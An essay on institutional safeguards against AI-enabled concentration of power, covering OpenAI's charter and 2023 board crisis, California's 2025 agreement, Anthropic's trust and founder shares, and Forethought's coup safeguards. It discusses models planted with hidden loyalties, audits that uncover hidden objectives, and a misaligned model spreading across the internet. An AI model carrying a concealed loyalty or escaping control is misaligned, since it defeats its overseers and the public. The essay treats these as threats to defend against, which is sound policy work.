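An outside reviewer can warn that a plan gives too much power to the people who wrote it, but they can ignore the warning unless a rule stops them. Such a rule works best if people adopt it before they know who will hold the power. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, participants who learned their side only after reading the evidence showed no self-serving bias, while exercises meant to reduce the bias in people who already knew their side have had mixed results. Legislators are in much the same position as the participants who read first if they set limits on a national AI project before anyone has the job of running it.

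A rule also avoids relying on decision-makers to judge their own trustworthiness, when they are the people least able to do so. A law that ends a leader's term after four years applies no matter how trustworthy the leader believes they are.

Members of Congress set their own pay, but under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, proposed in 1789 and ratified in 1992, a change takes effect only after the next House election. Members who vote for a rise can't be certain of receiving it, but they can be fairly confident, since most incumbents win re-election. A legislature could still borrow the idea by delaying new government powers over AI developers until after the next election, except in an emergency.

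Contenders for power stop wanting binding rules once they think their chance of winning is high enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contender values holding unchecked power at 2, living under someone else's at −1, and a world where binding limits prevent both at 0. If the contender's chance of winning is *p*, a contest without limits is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so the contender prefers limits as long as *p* is below one third. Five evenly matched contenders, each with a 20% chance, would all agree to limits, but one whose chance rises to 40% would refuse. Overconfidence can also prevent agreement when the contenders are evenly matched, because if each of the five believes it has a 40% chance, all of them will refuse, even though their chances can't add up to 200%.

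For an early promise to hold when it becomes inconvenient, it needs an enforcer the leader doesn't control and a trigger clear enough for people to agree on whether it has happened, and it must be hard to repeal. "We will not misuse our power" meets none of these requirements. "The chief executive may not use an unreleased model without a second director's approval, and an outside auditor will check every month" has a trigger and an enforcer, and a contract with a regulator could make it hard to repeal.

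### OpenAI's promises and its board

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". It was a good time to write an honest rule, because the founders had just spent months arguing by email about which of them might become a dictator, and nobody was close to building AGI. But the charter doesn't define "unduly" or appoint anyone outside the company to decide what it means.

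A second promise in the charter was more precise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious, so the promise would never apply if OpenAI thought all its rivals were reckless. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this promise.

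Altman published five new principles for OpenAI in April 2026. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), they omit the 2018 charter's promise to stop competing. That charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the new principles include commitments against concentrating AI power in any one organisation, including OpenAI, but describes them as broad enough to fit almost any decision. OpenAI therefore repeated a promise that nobody could test in the new principles, but left out the one with a measurable trigger.

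OpenAI's official mission has changed too. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, the nonprofit said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and aimed to be free of any need to make money (Fortune, 2026). The mission in the charter, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", includes neither aim. A company could claim to fulfill that mission while keeping nearly all of the power.

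The OpenAI board that removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had the legal right to do so, which is much stronger than a promise. But most of the company's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was soon back. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concern about AI safety.

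The LessWrong post *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* calls this institutional incorrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and OpenAI's chief executive was supposed to be answerable to a board in a similar way. The post takes no view on whether the board was right, and one could also see the employees as a check on directors who had explained themselves badly. Either way, the right to dismiss a leader has little effect if the people the company depends on will leave too. Many of those employees also owned a share of the profits, so they had a financial stake in the outcome.

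### The 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI's next big change gave it an outside enforcer. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) defended its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission against profit. It wrote that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large part of it. Critics doubted that the nonprofit would have much real control. The campaign Not For Private Gain pointed to reports that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could fire the company's directors. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned that state attorneys general, who supervise charities, might end up giving orders to a nonprofit too weak to carry them out.

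That October, California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own tests, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

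This agreement has all three features that the charter lacked. A court in San Francisco settles disputes. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, a deadline anyone can check. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement doesn't expressly give the attorney general a veto over those changes, though. Fortune quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement to go public at a good price.

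The attorney general, who enforces the memorandum, has interests as well. OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble praises the jobs and economic activity the company brings to the state. An attorney general might worry about losing those benefits by pressing the company too hard.

A bigger limitation here is that the agreement never directly mentions the danger of concentrated power. The company must publish the 2018 charter, which does mention it, but the safety committee's authority covers safety and security. A chief executive who quietly gave himself exclusive use of the best model might argue that he had made it more secure. The agreement also does nothing about what defeated the board in 2023. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is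 "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep such profits away from the people who choose its directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' new share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to choose the other three.

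The trust has four board seats, but a committee of the board can refuse its choice for one of them and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees, according to a TechCrunch story summarised by the Chinese site ifeng.com. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Without that seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each, so the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz warned. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent but exempts companies that someone already controls.

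Employees therefore hold the deciding vote in a dispute over that seat. They may use it well, since they understand the company and don't all think alike. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares in their company and admire its founders. A body whose members had no stake in the company would be a better tiebreaker.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by October. That left it with three of the six serving directors instead of the majority it was entitled to appoint, and under the rules before the listing Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke any tie. There may have been a good reason for the delay.

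It is also unclear how easily shareholders could abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a provision that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details. If the provision still applies after the listing and the founders' 50.1% counts toward the majority, outside investors can't use it without the founders' support. That would protect the trust from investors but make it more dependent on the founders.

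Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. That may help them check the company's own power, because people who have worked in powerful institutions have seen how those institutions go wrong.

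Anthropic created the trust years before it led the industry, but it gave the founders extra voting power in 2026, when everyone knew who would hold it and how much it was worth. Its leaders had no extra voting power before then, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The filing justifies the change by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, and somebody does have to be able to outvote shareholders whose desire for higher profits threatens costly safety work. But the company could have guarded against those shareholders just as well by giving the extra votes to the trust.

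### A rule inside the model

Anthropic has also tried to build a limit on itself into its product. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have historically needed. Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the people using the power can be held accountable, and whether they are acting openly.

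The clause withholds help from a leader who has judged badly, however sincere they are, but it doesn't improve the leader's judgement. The constitution also tells Claude to suspect that it has been manipulated if it becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good. Yudkowsky exempted well-designed AI from this kind of distrust, but Anthropic evidently doesn't trust its own design enough to do the same.

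A leader with a self-serving bias who asked an AI model for help gaining power would describe the request as a safety measure and probably believe it. "Help us restrict this model to a small group of trusted staff" could be a sensible precaution or the first step in a takeover, and the model would have information about only part of the plan. PowerBench's results also suggest that models are inconsistent in refusing requests for power.

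Anthropic can remove the clause at any time, because it writes the constitution and trains each new model. It can also train a version that refuses nothing. The published constitution covers the company's main public models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully follow it. For the clause to bind Anthropic, someone outside the company would have to check which versions exist and who uses them.

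### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules in their report on coups for Forethought, along with measures to make them harder to evade. They accept that a leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expect them to help, partly because some leaders might consider a coup only if they stumbled on an easy opportunity.

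| Safeguard | Error it limits | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how people may use AI | A leader's belief that their own use is harmless | The developer, if the rule is in a model's training; both parties together, if it is in a contract |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Too much trust in one's own models and colleagues | Whoever gives the auditors access, unless a law requires it |
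| Sharing capabilities among several parties | The belief that only one's own organisation is safe | Whoever controls the computers that run the model |
| Legislative approval | A government's low estimate of the danger of its own power | A majority of legislators, often from the leader's party |
| Court review | A leader's generous reading of their own legal authority | Legislators who change the law, or judges who defer |
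| Separated powers | A mistake by one office that the others don't share | Anyone able to appoint all the officeholders |
| Whistleblower protection | Outsiders' ignorance of what insiders have noticed | Legislators, or an employer that replaces its staff with AI |

Davidson and his co-authors propose three rules on the use of AI: AI systems should obey the law, no single person should command enough military AI for a coup, and governments should not use AI for party advantage. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may be legal, so developers would have to forbid them separately. Davidson and his co-authors have particular confidence in contracts because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that a government can get around this by dropping the supplier, so a contract term is much safer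 if every supplier insists on it.

The report cites an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors should therefore see the data, the code and the record of who changed it. A developer could also split the work, with one team writing the rules for a model's behaviour, another turning them into training data and a third doing the training, so that nobody acting alone could plant a loyalty in the model. After training, the developer could store copies of the model's digital fingerprint in several places. A later change in the fingerprint would show that someone had altered the model. These safeguards fail if the developer's leaders can switch them off, so the report recommends security that holds even against those leaders.

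**Sharing capabilities.** A leader who thinks nobody else can be trusted with a powerful model will see no reason to share it. The report recommends giving employees and auditors the same ability to do AI research as company leaders, because otherwise they couldn't detect a sophisticated hidden loyalty in a model. Tools for finding security flaws should go first to the people defending important systems. An unpublished proposal cited in the report would exclude from that group anyone well placed to tamper with a model, including the company's executives.

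**Legislatures and courts.** If a country did create a single AI project, the report suggests that its legislature approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and perhaps its riskiest decisions, and that members of every major party receive information about what the project can do. Opposition members have a reason to look for abuses that the governing party would rather not find, though they may exaggerate them. Judges could have a veto over some orders to military AI. They would be good at deciding whether a leader has stayed within the law but much worse at deciding whether a danger is real, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic show. A court also needs someone to bring a case, which people can't do if they don't know a programme exists.

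Davidson and his co-authors want no single official in a central project to have much power to act alone. They cite the wartime Quebec Agreement as an international precedent. It set up a committee of American, British and Canadian representatives to manage work on nuclear weapons. But officials who owe their jobs to the same president might all underestimate the danger of the president's power.

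Employees need a secure way to report abuses and protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk would not cover a gradual and bloodless seizure of power. An employee who reported one might have to rely on older laws that protect people who report crimes, but the seizure might not involve a crime. The report also suggests configuring AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would become more important as AI replaced employees who might otherwise report abuses, but the employer would still control the system that sends the alerts.

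### Three objections

Approval takes time, which may be short in a real emergency. If a misaligned model is spreading across the internet, a government can't wait for a committee to meet. The best solution is to decide beforehand who may act first and for how long, and to make the emergency power lapse unless someone else renews it.

American law shows why it matters whether emergency powers continue or expire by default. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, and since then Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If emergencies had expired after 60 days without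 a vote to continue them, Trump would have needed a majority in Congress to keep his in force. An automatic limit could end a justified measure too early, but the legislature can extend the measure if it agrees that the danger remains.

The second objection is that sharing a dangerous capability makes it more likely to leak. It does, but most of the protection comes from the first few additional parties. Suppose, with invented figures, that each party with access has a 50% chance of missing an attempted seizure of power and a 1% chance of letting the model leak, and that these chances are independent. With one party, there is a 50% chance that nobody notices and a 1% chance of a leak. With five, the figures are about 3% and 5%. With twenty, the chance of a leak rises to 18%, while the chance that nobody notices only falls from 3% to nearly zero. A few well-chosen parties are therefore better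 than one or twenty, as long as they are independent. They also don't need copies of the model. They could use it on the developer's computers while others monitored them, or in the most dangerous cases only inspect the log of who had used it.

Interested parties also write many of these rules. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first people who would oversee them, and OpenAI wrote its own charter. Finding a neutral author would take a very long time, so a better remedy is to require the consent of someone with different interests to adopt or change a rule. OpenAI's restructuring is a modest success of this kind. In May 2025 its critics could not tell whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the company's directors, and by October the company had promised a state official that the nonprofit would have that power.

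Readers can also test a rule by imagining it applied to a competitor. If Anthropic's founders would object to Altman holding a permanent 50.1% of the vote at OpenAI, they should be able to explain why their own share is different without appealing to their good character.

### A proposal: the decision record

The safeguards above mostly restrict what leaders may do, but a further proposed rule would restrict how they decide. A company or government would have to file a short record before taking any step that increased its own control over AI, stating who gains, which options it rejected and what evidence would reverse the choice. The entries below are an invented example of what such a record might have contained for Anthropic's founder share.

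| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who gains | Seven founders, who receive a majority of the general vote and the choice of three directors |
| Options rejected, with reasons | Giving the votes to the trust; ending the founders' extra votes after five years |
| Evidence that would reverse the choice | The founders use their votes to weaken the trust, or refuse an outside evaluator access that they had promised |
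| Who decides whether that has happened | A retired judge whom the founders can't dismiss |
| Next review | Two years after the listing |

Before a decision took effect, leaders would have to record who would benefit from it, which options they rejected, and what would make them reverse it. The timing matters because people are good at finding reasons for a choice they have already made. Listing the beneficiaries would draw attention to any stake the leaders had in the decision. Listing the rejected options would show whether they had compared their choice with only the most frightening alternative. Stating what would make them reverse the decision would require them to imagine being wrong while they could still change course.

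An outside body would keep the record so that nobody could quietly rewrite it. Where publication would help an attacker, legislators or a judge with security clearance could hold the secret parts, and the public could read the rest. The record would bind decision-makers because the new power would end if the evidence specified as grounds for reversal appeared, unless an independent body voted to continue it.

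Leaders would be tempted to choose a condition that could never be met, such as proof that they had become dictators. To prevent this, the outside body could ask people who would lose influence to suggest conditions, then choose from their suggestions. Those people may exaggerate the danger, but that would not affect whether a condition such as "more than ten people have unrestricted access" is met.

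A dishonest leader could still file false reasons. Judge Lin could compare the Defense Department's warnings about Anthropic with what the department's officials were writing in private, but only because the company could afford to sue. A record filed in advance would let auditors and legislators make the same comparison without waiting for a lawsuit.
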